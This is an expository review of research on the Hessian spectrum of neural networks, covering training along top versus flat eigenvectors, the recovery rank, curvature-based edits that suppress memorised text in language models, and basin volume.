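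Compensation explains part of the gap. Matveev and colleagues repeated the teacher–student comparison, recalculating the best output weights after each deletion. The number of parameters left after deleting whole neurons then became almost constant for students wider than the teacher. The other two methods still kept more parameters as the student got wider. The recalculation is a substantial change, since the output layer holds about half of a student's weights.

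Fernandez and colleagues found an overlap between large weights and top eigenvectors, but it is much too small for deleting the smallest weights to have the same effect as a projection.

A small recovery rank also doesn't mean that the network can be stored in a small file. Each eigenvector has as many entries as the network has parameters, so storing 1,000 of them for the largest MNIST network would take 153 million numbers, a thousand times as many as the network itself. Compression requires directions that can be described with few numbers.

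*EigenDamage* gets these from an approximation that treats each layer's curvature as a product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the eigenvectors of the two matrices contain 20,000 numbers, whereas those of the layer's full Hessian would contain 100 million. By pruning along these directions in several rounds, Wang and colleagues made an image classifier ten times smaller with negligible loss of accuracy. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) and *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) use similar layer-by-layer approximations to compress language models. These results show that directions adapted to the network's function can be useful in practice, but they don't show how many eigenvectors of the full Hessian a network needs.

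### Projections a long way from the trained network

The behavioural Hessian describes the network near its trained parameters, but a network rebuilt from a few eigenvectors can be far from those parameters. In Haink's digit classifier, the quadratic model was accurate only up to a distance of about 0.1 along the two eigenvectors tested.

Matveev and colleagues compared the quadratic prediction with the actual behavioural loss as they added eigenvectors. The prediction was too high with few eigenvectors and of the right order of magnitude around the recovery rank. In students wider than the teacher, it was too low with many eigenvectors, when only nearly flat directions were missing. Leaving out those directions increased the loss more than expected from their curvature.

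A direction with no curvature can still be necessary to reproduce a trained network. In the two-parameter network, with zero as the reference point and an input of 1, the displacement to (1, 1) lies entirely along the top eigenvector, so that eigenvector alone reproduces the network exactly. At the equivalent point (2, ½), the top eigenvector points along (½, 2). Keeping only that component gives weights of about 0.24 and 0.94, whose product is 0.22 instead of 1. The behavioural loss is then about 0.30, compared with 0.5 at the reference point. Restoring the function also requires the second eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is exactly zero. The better order, by λc², would also put this eigenvector last, because its λc² is zero too.

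The recovery rank therefore depends both on the function and on how the parameters represent it. Matveev and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the hidden units of a ReLU network changes its top eigenvectors, and call for tests with different parameterisations.

### How few is "only a few"?

The teacher–student result supports a modest version of the claim, that once a network is large enough for its task, extra parameters add few directions that matter at a moderate tolerance. If 10.8 directions per neuron held from the first neuron onwards, a student as wide as the teacher would still need about 108 directions for its 220 parameters, or nearly half as many directions as parameters.

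The levelling-off also disappears when the tolerance is tight. When Matveev and colleagues required a loss of at most 0.01, or 98 per cent of the improvement, the recovery rank kept growing with width. It approached the number of eigenvectors they had kept, which were all those with eigenvalues above a millionth of the largest. Some students could not reach the tolerance even with all of these. Matveev and colleagues attribute the growth to the many directions with small but nonzero curvature, which become more numerous as width increases.

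On MNIST, networks rebuilt from 12,000 eigenvectors each were still slightly less accurate than the originals. This number is 8 per cent of the parameter count for the widest network and 45 per cent for the narrowest. Kühn and Rosenow found only about 900 steep directions in a network with 410,880 parameters, but they counted directions by curvature and did not try to rebuild the network from them.

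None of these experiments supports keeping only the outliers, and none shows how the recovery rank behaves in large models. The MNIST experiments took about 150 hours of GPU time for networks with at most 152,970 parameters, and Matveev and colleagues expect larger networks to require working on one block of parameters at a time or using fewer inputs.

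## Does training move only along the top eigenvectors?

A classifier usually learns about as well as before when researchers remove the components of its updates along the top Hessian eigenvectors, but it stops learning when they restrict its updates to those directions. This happens even though the gradient of the loss often points almost entirely along the top eigenvectors during training.

### The case for a tiny subspace

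Gradient descent changes the parameters by −ηg at each step, where g is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent computes g from all the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the more common method, estimates g from a small random batch, which adds noise to every step.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained image classifiers with SGD and split the full-batch gradient into a component along the top k eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes, and a component along the rest. The top component's share of the gradient's squared length was small at first but soon rose to nearly one. They saw this in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and in a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

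For a wider range of networks, they used a test that needs less computation, the cosine similarity between g and Hg. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.99, including in networks trained with the Adam optimiser, on random labels or on a regression task. They estimated that a random vector in the top subspace would score about 0.87. This test is less conclusive, because a gradient along any single eigenvector scores 1 if its eigenvalue is positive, however small.

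The top subspace also changed slowly. The space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors after about 100 steps overlapped substantially with the space they spanned much later in training, even when the individual eigenvectors rotated within it. The space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors was not similarly stable. With ten classes, the overlap began to drop once the subspace had more than nine dimensions. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) connects this to the class means: with C classes, the top C − 1 eigenvectors span the differences between each class's mean gradient and the overall gradient. These differences change slowly if the loss, both on the whole dataset and on each class, has little curvature outside the top subspace.

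To first order, a gradient step lowers the loss by η‖g‖². If 99 per cent of ‖g‖² lies in the top subspace, a step confined to that subspace should achieve 99 per cent of the decrease. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that, if the linear approximation is valid, gradient descent may happen mostly in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

### Training with and without the top component

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* by projecting the updates. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and a two-layer transformer to classify 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The top subspace had ten dimensions for the two image tasks and two for the reviews.

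Each network first trained normally, with batches of 50 examples. Once the top component made up more than 95 per cent of the gradient's length, on a running average, training switched to one of two modified methods. The first kept only the part of each update in the top subspace, and the second kept only the rest. Both methods recomputed the top eigenvectors at every step, so outdated eigenvectors can't explain the results.

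When each update kept only the top component, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly, and the weights stayed close to their values at the switch. When the top component was removed instead, the loss fell as fast as under ordinary SGD, although this removed most of each update. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53 per cent for the convolutional network and about 69 per cent for the transformer.

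Training on the top component alone also failed with cross-entropy loss, and in VGG11 and a small ResNet. Song and colleagues did not report results for these cases with the top component removed.

### One steep direction and one shallow one

A loss with two parameters shows how the gradient can point in a direction that brings no progress. Song and colleagues use

L = ½(1000x² + y²),

with eigenvalue 1,000 along x and 1 along y. At a learning rate of 0.0001, each full-batch step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999, so x halves in about seven steps and y in about 7,000. Full-batch gradient descent soon reaches the floor of the valley, where x is nearly zero and the gradient points along y.

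To add noise, they split L into two training examples with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy, and SGD picks one at random at each step. The noise keeps pushing the parameters off the valley floor. At (0.01, 0.5), for instance, the full gradient is (10, 0.5), so the x component is 99.9 per cent as long as the whole gradient. Yet x contributes 0.05 to the loss and y contributes 0.125.

If we allow movement only along x, one example moves x from 0.01 to 0.004 and the other moves it to 0.014, so the average contribution of x to the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.053. The linear approximation predicts a decrease of 0.01, but the curvature term adds 0.013. If we allow movement only along y, the average loss falls by about 0.000025. These tiny decreases accumulate over thousands of steps, whereas the movements along x mostly cancel.

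*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for quadratic losses. If the top eigenvalues are sufficiently larger than the rest, there is a range of learning rates for which steps in the top subspace raise the expected loss while steps outside it lower the loss. In the two-parameter example, at (0.01, 0.5), this range runs from about 0.00008 to 0.4. The proof assumes that the top directions make up a fixed share of all directions as the number of parameters grows, which doesn't match a classifier with ten outliers among millions of eigenvalues.

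The two-parameter loss doesn't fully explain why networks learn so well without the top component. If x stays at 0.01, the loss can't fall below 0.05. In a real network, the eigenvectors rotate during training, so removing the top component at each step doesn't necessarily freeze the same directions.

Song and colleagues tested the role of noise by switching the digit classifier from SGD to full-batch gradient descent. The top component's share of the gradient quickly fell to about zero, then quickly returned to about one when they switched back. The two methods nevertheless followed nearly the same path through parameter space. Adding artificial noise or using smaller batches also strengthened the gradient's alignment with the top eigenvectors.

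Large steps can have the same effect without any noise. If the learning rate in the two-parameter example is 0.002, each full-batch step multiplies x by 1 − 0.002 × 1000 = −1, so x bounces from one side of the valley to the other while y shrinks by 0.2 per cent per step. In neural networks, the largest eigenvalue often rises during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, the value at which this bouncing begins, and then stays near it, a regime called the edge of stability. For the digit classifier at a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. Once the largest eigenvalue reached it, the gradient aligned with the top subspace, and the two projected methods again gave opposite results.

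Optimisers such as Adam seem to benefit from moving further along the shallow directions. Song and colleagues calculated an effective learning rate for each component of the gradient, meaning the rate at which plain gradient descent would move equally far along that component. The averages below cover the transformer's first 1,000 full-batch steps.

| Method | Effective rate in the top subspace | Effective rate outside it |
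|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Across their experiments, a higher rate outside the top subspace correlated with faster training. The few optimisers compared also differed in other ways, so later experiments that changed one component at a time are stronger evidence.

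### Speed and stability

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, rescaled the two components separately in a transformer with two million parameters. Changing the size of the top component hardly affected how fast the network learned, but enlarging it made the loss spike more often. Tripling the other component sped up training considerably. Tripling both made training diverge, so simply raising the learning rate doesn't give the same benefit.

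They then halved the top component and quadrupled the rest while training two image classifiers, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. After 50 passes through the data, these networks matched the test accuracy that ordinary training reached after 200. A similar method needed about half as many steps as the standard optimiser, AdamW, for language models with 72 million and 134 million parameters and for a small vision transformer. Each step took roughly 10 to 20 per cent longer.

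The evidence from the larger models is less direct because computing their top eigenvectors repeatedly would have been too slow. Zhou and colleagues instead estimated the steep directions from recent updates, one block of parameters at a time. The method assumes that the parameters bounce most along steep directions, so those directions dominate the variation between updates. In the small transformer, the estimate closely matched the true top eigenvectors.

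The top component is still useful. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) removed it from the first step onward. For a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ten directions removed and a learning rate of 0.001, test accuracy was 42.3 or 42.4 per cent, depending on how many images they used to estimate the Hessian, compared with 42.0 per cent for ordinary SGD. At a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy was 53.9 or 53.5 per cent without the top component and 54.8 per cent with it.

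At higher learning rates, training without the top component often became unstable. In a fully connected network with a learning rate of 0.1 and 20 directions removed, accuracy was between 20 and 33 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for SGD. The largest eigenvalues kept growing instead of levelling off, and the gradients grew too. Movement in the top subspace therefore seems to help limit the curvature, even when it doesn't lower the loss directly. Song and colleagues also found that training on the top component alone reduces the largest eigenvalue.

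The top component also helps reduce the loss at the very start of training. When Zakarin and Singh switched a digit classifier to the top component alone at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50. This fits the two-parameter example, in which the steep direction accounts for nearly all of the initial loss and settles within a few dozen steps.

In experiments that mixed the two components in different proportions, increasing the contribution from outside the top subspace lowered training loss, but the runs with the highest test accuracy gave relatively more weight to the top component. A method that learns faster without the top component may produce a network that generalises less well. These experiments used small networks and only 5,000 images, so it is unclear whether the trade-off holds for larger networks and datasets.

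The main result also holds when several computers train a network in parallel. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, used four workers that each took five SGD steps and then averaged their parameters. On digits, photographs and film reviews, keeping only the top component of the averaged movement made training stall or diverge, while removing that component left training about as fast as before. The workers' parameters differed most along the steep directions, as one would expect if much of the movement there is noise. Averaging cancels part of these differences.

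### Directions that training leaves unchanged

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, found that little learning happens along a large set of directions that they also call the "bulk". The projection experiments, by contrast, might suggest that most learning happens along the flat directions.

They treated the whole of training as a function that turns initial parameters into final ones, and computed its matrix of first derivatives, the training Jacobian J. If we shift the starting point by a small vector δ, the trained parameters shift by about Jδ. The singular values of J are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks such shifts along a particular set of perpendicular directions. For a quadratic loss, training for a time t in very small steps multiplies a shift along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by

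e^(−λt).

The factor is near zero along a steep direction, because training reaches the same minimum wherever it starts, and rises to one along an exactly degenerate direction, where training never changes the parameters.

Belrose and Scherlis computed J for a 4,810-parameter network that classifies small images of handwritten digits. About 3,000 of J's singular values were extremely close to one, and in these cases the shift also kept its direction. Roughly 500 were larger than one, some by orders of magnitude, so training amplified small differences in the starting point. About 750 were clearly smaller than one. These counts don't add up to 4,810 because the boundaries between the groups are gradual.

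Direct measurements showed that the parameters changed little along the bulk compared with the other directions. A singular value of one doesn't show this by itself, since training could move every starting point by the same amount. Along one typical bulk direction, shifts to the starting point of any size from 0.001 to 1,000 passed through training almost unchanged. Along the direction with the largest singular value, the linear approximation broke down for shifts between 0.1 and 1.

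They also trained the network within different subspaces. With the bulk directions alone, it made no progress until the subspace had about 4,000 dimensions, by which point it included many directions whose singular values were not close to one. When they excluded the bulk, the network trained essentially as well as it did without restrictions. Around 300 directions with the smallest singular values were enough for effective training, as were around 1,000 with the largest.

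To test whether the bulk affects the trained network's behaviour, they shifted its final weights by one unit along each direction and compared the predicted probabilities before and after. On test images of digits, shifts along the bulk barely changed the predictions, while shifts along other directions changed them noticeably. On images of random noise, shifts along the bulk changed the predictions about as much as other shifts did. On digits with inverted colours, the effect of the bulk was no longer dramatically smaller than that of the other directions.

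A pixel that is blank in every training image shows how this can happen. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights attached to that pixel never change during training. Changing them afterwards doesn't affect the network's output on ordinary digits, because the pixel is still zero. In an inverted image the pixel is bright, so the untrained weights influence the output. The same applies to any pattern of pixels that hardly varies in the training data, like the low-variance image directions in Kühn and Rosenow's analysis.

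Other tests confirmed that the bulk depends mainly on the images. The bulks of networks with different random starting points were much more similar than chance would produce, and so were the bulks of a network trained on correct labels and one trained on shuffled labels. When Belrose and Scherlis trained a network on random noise instead of digits, very few singular values were close to one.

They also examined how the outputs of an untrained network respond to its parameters. For the test digits, about 600 directions had an extremely small effect on the outputs, and these overlapped strongly with the bulk. For noise images, only 65 directions had such a small effect. Since 600 is far fewer than the 3,000 bulk directions, most bulk directions do affect the outputs somewhat before training, even if too little for training to move the parameters much along them.

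This network is tiny by current standards. Most of the singular values were also close to one for a LeNet-5 with 61,706 parameters, but computing them took hundreds of CPU-days. Belrose and Scherlis did not obtain the corresponding directions, so they could not repeat the tests on unfamiliar images.

### Two meanings of "bulk"

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they define the bulk differently. Song and colleagues use the term for everything outside the top two or ten eigenvectors, while Belrose and Scherlis use it for the directions that training leaves unchanged.

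If the loss is quadratic and has the example spectrum, 10,000 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 remove practically all of the initial distance from the minimum along the ten directions with eigenvalue 10. They remove more than 99.99 per cent along the thousand with eigenvalue 0.1, but only about 0.1 per cent along the million with eigenvalue 0.00001. Song and colleagues' bulk would include both the thousand and the million, whereas Belrose and Scherlis's would include only the million. The top ten directions settle within the first hundred steps, so most of the useful movement after that is along the middle thousand.

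Real networks appear to have a middle group too. In Belrose and Scherlis's network, about 1,800 singular values were not close to one. Setting aside the top ten eigenvectors would leave nearly all of these 1,800 directions in Song and colleagues' bulk. This comparison is approximate, because Hessian eigenvectors change during training while the Jacobian's directions describe a complete run, and neither team measured both in the same network. But a large middle group would also help explain why Matveev's team and Haink needed thousands of eigenvectors to rebuild a digit classifier.

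Training in a small subspace may still work if the subspace isn't chosen by curvature alone. Song and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which other researchers trained a ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 in 15 dimensions without losing accuracy. Those researchers had found the 15 directions by recording how the parameters moved during training. In the two-parameter example, the same procedure would find a direction close to y, which is at right angles to the top eigenvector.

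AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation, such as the heat or wave equation. At each step, they ranked the Hessian eigenvectors by their share of the gradient's squared length, regardless of eigenvalue, and kept just enough for their combined share to reach a threshold very close to one. When they also adjusted the length of each step, training in this small, changing subspace matched ordinary training.

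This supports the view that training doesn't need every direction outside the top subspace at once. But the rule is designed to keep nearly all of the current gradient, so each restricted step necessarily resembles the ordinary one. The selection also changes from step to step, so a full training run may use many more directions than any single step.

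## What does a network lose when its flat directions are removed?

When researchers removed the low-curvature components from three layers of a language model, the model lost most of its ability to recite memorised text. It also lost some factual knowledge and some of its ability to do arithmetic, but it could still reason from information in the prompt. The Hessian averages over many examples, so a direction can look flat even if it matters a lot for a few of them.

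### Flat on average, steep for one example

Suppose a network has 1,000 training examples, and the loss on each has curvature 1 along its own direction, orthogonal to all the others. Along each of these directions, the loss on the other 999 examples has no curvature, so the average curvature is 0.001. If another direction has curvature 1 for every example, its average is 1. In a plot of the spectrum, this shared direction would be an outlier and the other thousand would belong to the bulk.

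Suppose the trained weights have a component of 2 along one example's own direction. In the quadratic model, setting that component to zero raises the loss on that example by ½ × 1 × 2² = 2, which under cross-entropy divides the probability of the correct answer by about seven. The average loss over the thousand examples rises by only 0.002, so the direction can hold everything the network has learned about that example and still look flat. If the weights have a component of 2 along each of the thousand directions, setting them all to zero raises the average loss by 2, as much as removing the same component from the shared direction.

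The average curvature alone doesn't identify such directions. A value of 0.001 could also come from 1,000 examples with a curvature of 0.001 each. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, distinguish the two cases with a participation ratio. If cᵢ is the curvature of example i along a direction and there are n examples, the ratio is

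(Σcᵢ)² / (n Σcᵢ²).

It equals 1 if all the examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, argue that memorised content lies in directions that are flat when curvature is averaged over many examples, because each memorised example is steep in a different direction. They build on earlier findings that the loss is unusually sharp around memorised examples. This premise is partly an extrapolation, since two of the main studies they cite measured curvature with respect to the inputs rather than the weights. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) gives a similar theoretical account, in which models memorise along directions nearly at right angles to the main signal, but allows that verbatim recall in language models may involve other mechanisms.

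### Estimating the curvature of a weight matrix

To find the flat directions of a language model with seven billion parameters, Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It handles one weight matrix W at a time. Let a be the activations that enter W, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the weight from input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ, so the part of the Gauss–Newton matrix that belongs to W contains averages of

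gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ.

K-FAC replaces each average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ with the average of gᵢgₖ times the average of aⱼaₗ. This leaves two small matrices, one for the gradients g and one for the activations a. The pruning method *EigenDamage* uses this approximation.

If uᵢ is an eigenvector of the gradient matrix with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of the activation matrix with eigenvalue μⱼ, then uᵢvⱼᵀ is a direction in weight space with estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ. This estimate is small if the activations are usually weak along vⱼ or if the loss hardly responds to changes along uᵢ. For example, gradient eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 and activation eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1 give four estimated curvatures of 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.001.

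*AI Engram* (2026) explains that K-FAC assumes that layers don't interact and that, within a layer, the activations are independent of the gradients. Granziol and Juarev found that the first assumption can be badly wrong in language models.

The errors may matter less when the aim is only to find flat directions. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, restricting the second stage to directions that were flat for the digits. Finding those directions with K-FAC gave a trade-off between the two tasks reasonably close to the one obtained with the exact Gauss–Newton matrix. This comparison with the exact matrix isn't possible for a large language model.

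### Removing the flattest components

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public. They collected activations and gradients from about 20 million tokens of text. For the gradients they drew labels from the model's own predictions, so the resulting curvature describes the sensitivity of its outputs, as the behavioural Hessian does. They then wrote each weight matrix as a sum of components,

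W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

They ranked each matrix's components by λᵢμⱼ, kept the steepest ones that together made up 60 per cent of its total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three matrices in each fully connected block of layers 23, 24 and 25 in a 32-layer network.

This rule removes more than the nearly flat directions. The example spectrum has a total curvature of 210, so the rule would keep the ten directions with eigenvalue 10 and 260 of the thousand with eigenvalue 0.1. It would discard the other 740 and the million flattest.

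The ranking also leaves out the size of each component. Matveev and colleagues found it more efficient to order by λc², which includes that size. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a code project that aims to reproduce the edit on a smaller model, proposes ranking by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² instead, but it lists no measured results.

To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They chose the layers and the cut-off using 500 such passages and tested the edit on 500 others. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of well-known quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings. They compared the edit with two others, one based on singular value decomposition (SVD) and one called BalancedSubnet.

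| | Original | K-FAC edit | SVD edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the K-FAC edit raised that loss by about 0.18. The increase is noticeable but small compared with the drop in recitation, which the edit almost eliminated.

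Exact recitation is a strict test, because a model that got each token right with 93 per cent probability, independently of the others, would complete only about 3 per cent of 48-token passages. The edited model did worse than that, matching 6.6 tokens on average. But positional changes to the prompts raised this average to 13.3 tokens, so some of the memorised text was still recoverable. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed all of it.

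BalancedSubnet uses examples of the text to be forgotten to learn which parameters to switch off, and its effect transferred poorly to the quotations. The SVD edit is a more important comparison because it uses no curvature information. It splits a weight matrix into components and discards those that contribute least to the matrix. On the 7B model it worked about as well as K-FAC, but on the 1B version it left 39.6 per cent of the quotations intact, compared with 27.7 per cent for K-FAC.

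Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large singular components happen to line up with the main directions of the activations, but they didn't test this directly. Their results therefore support the claim that recitation depends on minor components of the weights more strongly than the claim that curvature is the best way to find those components.

Memorised text and other text both produce activations along the flattest and steepest eigenvectors, but in different proportions. At the input to layer 22's fully connected block, activations along the flattest half of the eigenvectors were 23 per cent stronger for memorised text than for other text, while those along the steepest tenth were 26 per cent stronger for other text.

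### Facts, arithmetic and logic

The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The next table gives accuracy after the edit as a share of the original model's accuracy on selected benchmarks.

| Task | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Recall of facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

This pattern also appears within individual benchmarks, so differences in test format don't explain it. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 per cent when the prompt included a relevant article. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, accuracy fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent in mathematics and stayed at about 26 per cent in computer science.

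The losses in mathematics seem to come mostly from arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using the same wording as the original model, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Outside mathematics, accuracy on the object-counting puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard also fell, from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent, although accuracy on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent.

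The third step of the argument about informative eigenvectors, that the top ones hold the information about what a network computes, therefore fits some abilities better than others. The steep components were enough for most of the reasoning tests but not for much of the model's specific knowledge, which is a large part of what a language model computes.

Arithmetic is harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may have memorised many sums, or exact calculation may require specialised directions that few other tasks use. If the second is right, the flat directions contain part of a general method as well as stored answers.

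Accuracy fell most on rare facts. Among 26 kinds of factual relation, accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent of its original level, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city changed by only a few points. The evidence about rarity is indirect, because Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by a related property of an earlier OLMo model instead of counting how often each fact appeared in the training data.

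In an earlier paper, *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that removing small singular components sometimes corrected a language model's answers, most often about facts that were rare in its training data. When they kept only the small components, the model sometimes gave a wrong answer of the right type. Small components may therefore hold some rare facts and interfere with others. These corrections are compatible with a fall in accuracy because they occurred on questions that the original model had answered wrongly, whereas a fall in accuracy comes from questions it had answered correctly.

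### Images with the wrong labels

Removing flat directions can improve a classifier trained on some incorrect labels. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet photographs, 10 per cent of which had random labels. The network could learn the random labels only by memorising them, because no general rule predicts them.

They then edited the fully connected blocks in the first and last layers, keeping 75 per cent of the curvature. The share of mislabelled images to which the network gave the memorised label fell from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and the share to which it gave the true label rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent, still below the 77.2 per cent of a network trained only on correct labels. The SVD edit removed memorised labels equally well but raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8 per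 cent, so the curvature information did help here.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the averaging explanation more directly in ResNet-20, a smaller classifier for which they could compute each layer's Gauss–Newton matrix without K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained the network until it classified every training image correctly. They then kept only the components of the weights along a layer's top eigenvectors. With about 45 eigenvectors kept in the first layer, the network was nearly as accurate as before on the photographs but classified less than 30 per cent of the noise images correctly.

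In the last layer, however, accuracy on the photographs and on the noise images recovered together, and about 5 per cent of the directions were enough for both. Memorised content can therefore be in steep directions too. Merullo and colleagues edited only the layers where their method worked best, so their results don't show that it would work throughout the network.

The participation ratios fit the averaging explanation for noise images but not for mislabelled photographs. In the first layer, the photographs contributed most to the steep directions and the noise images to the flat ones. When Bernstein and colleagues instead mislabelled 10 per cent of the photographs, the ratio of contributions from correctly and wrongly labelled photographs stayed constant across the spectrum. This may be because a mislabelled photograph still looks like other photographs, so it needn't have steep directions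 of its own.

Even the noise images were not independent of each other. With ten classes, a single image has at most nine directions of nonzero curvature in a layer. Removing all nine for one noise image hardly changed accuracy on the photographs, but lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100 to 75.6 per cent. If each image's directions were perpendicular to those of every other image, as in the example with 1,000 directions, the other noise images would have been unaffected.

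When Bernstein and colleagues edited all the layers of the classifier with wrong labels, the steep directions favoured the true labels only if the curvature was computed from correctly labelled images alone. Using the method to clean up such a network might therefore require already knowing which labels are wrong.

### Weak signals and noise

A linear model helps to explain both the improvement and the loss of rare facts. Bernstein and colleagues consider n training examples with noisy labels, r informative features and d irrelevant ones. A model fitted to all the features uses the irrelevant ones to match part of the noise. Deleting their weights afterwards lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

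σ²·d / (n − r − d − 1),

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, ten informative features and 100 irrelevant ones, the error falls by 0.11σ². With 500 irrelevant features, it falls by 1.02σ².

In practice, nobody can tell the algorithm which features are irrelevant, so it has to go by eigenvalues. If each irrelevant feature has variance 1, an informative feature stands out only if its variance exceeds

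1 + √(d/(n − r)),

which is about 1.32 in the case with 100 irrelevant features. Below this threshold, the estimated eigenvectors mix informative features with irrelevant ones, and discarding the flat directions removes some of both. When few labels are wrong, it is then best to keep every direction. When many are wrong, the best cut-off lies somewhere in the middle. A fact that appears in only a few training documents resembles a feature with low variance: it is useful, but hard to separate from noise.

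### Writing new knowledge into flat directions

If flat directions can hold specific knowledge, training should be able to add knowledge there without disturbing general skills. Ikram and colleagues did this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They estimated its curvature on Wikipedia text, then trained it on 3,000 new facts after removing the high-curvature part of each gradient.

After the edit, the model reproduced 80.5 per cent of the new facts in a question-and-answer format, up from 2.1 per cent, and 57.4 per cent without that format. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 73.5 to 76.0 per cent, and its general knowledge scores did not change. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model only 46.8 per cent of the facts and cut its mathematics score to 50.0 per cent. The flat directions evidently have room for thousands of facts, although this doesn't show that the original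 training had stored any there.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, use flat directions for forgetting as well as learning. They restrict each change ΔW to directions in which the gradient and activation eigenvalues are both small. If κ is the largest curvature left in a weight matrix, then in the quadratic model and under the assumptions of K-FAC, the loss on the data they want to preserve rises by at most

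½κ‖ΔW‖²

for each matrix they change.

On two standard tests of forgetting, models edited this way lost much of the targeted knowledge and kept nearly as much of their other knowledge as models retrained from scratch without the targeted material. Directions that were flat for the text to be preserved therefore mattered for the text to be forgotten.

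## Can a basin's size be measured when most directions are flat?

The volume of a loss basin depends mostly on its flattest directions, which are the hardest to measure. A single eigenvalue of zero makes the volume infinite in the quadratic model. Researchers can make it finite by adding a constant to every eigenvalue or by limiting how far the parameters may move, but the volume then depends on the constant or limit they choose.

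### The volume of an ellipsoid

In the quadratic model, the region where the loss stays below T is an ellipsoid that reaches a distance of √(2T/λ) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Stretching a ball along one axis multiplies its volume by the same factor. If V_N is the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1, the basin therefore has volume

V = V_N · √(2T/λ₁) · √(2T/λ₂) · … · √(2T/λ_N) = V_N · (2T)^(N/2) / √(λ₁λ₂…λ_N).

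The volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the eigenvalues. Such products are extremely large or small, so it is easier to use the natural logarithm:

ln V = constant − ½ (ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λ_N).

Scaling an eigenvalue by a given factor changes the log volume by the same amount in every direction, however large or small the eigenvalue is. In the example spectrum, halving all ten top eigenvalues adds ½ × 10 × ln 2 ≈ 3.5 to the log volume, which makes the basin 32 times larger. Lowering the million smallest eigenvalues by 1 per cent adds about 5,000, which multiplies the volume by a number with more than 2,000 digits. The top eigenvectors therefore have almost no influence on the basin's volume, whatever can be learned from them about the network's function.

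A basin's volume is hard to measure because the Lanczos method resolves the smallest eigenvalues worst. If it could not distinguish 0.00001 from 0.000001 for the million smallest eigenvalues, the log volume would be uncertain by 1.15 million.

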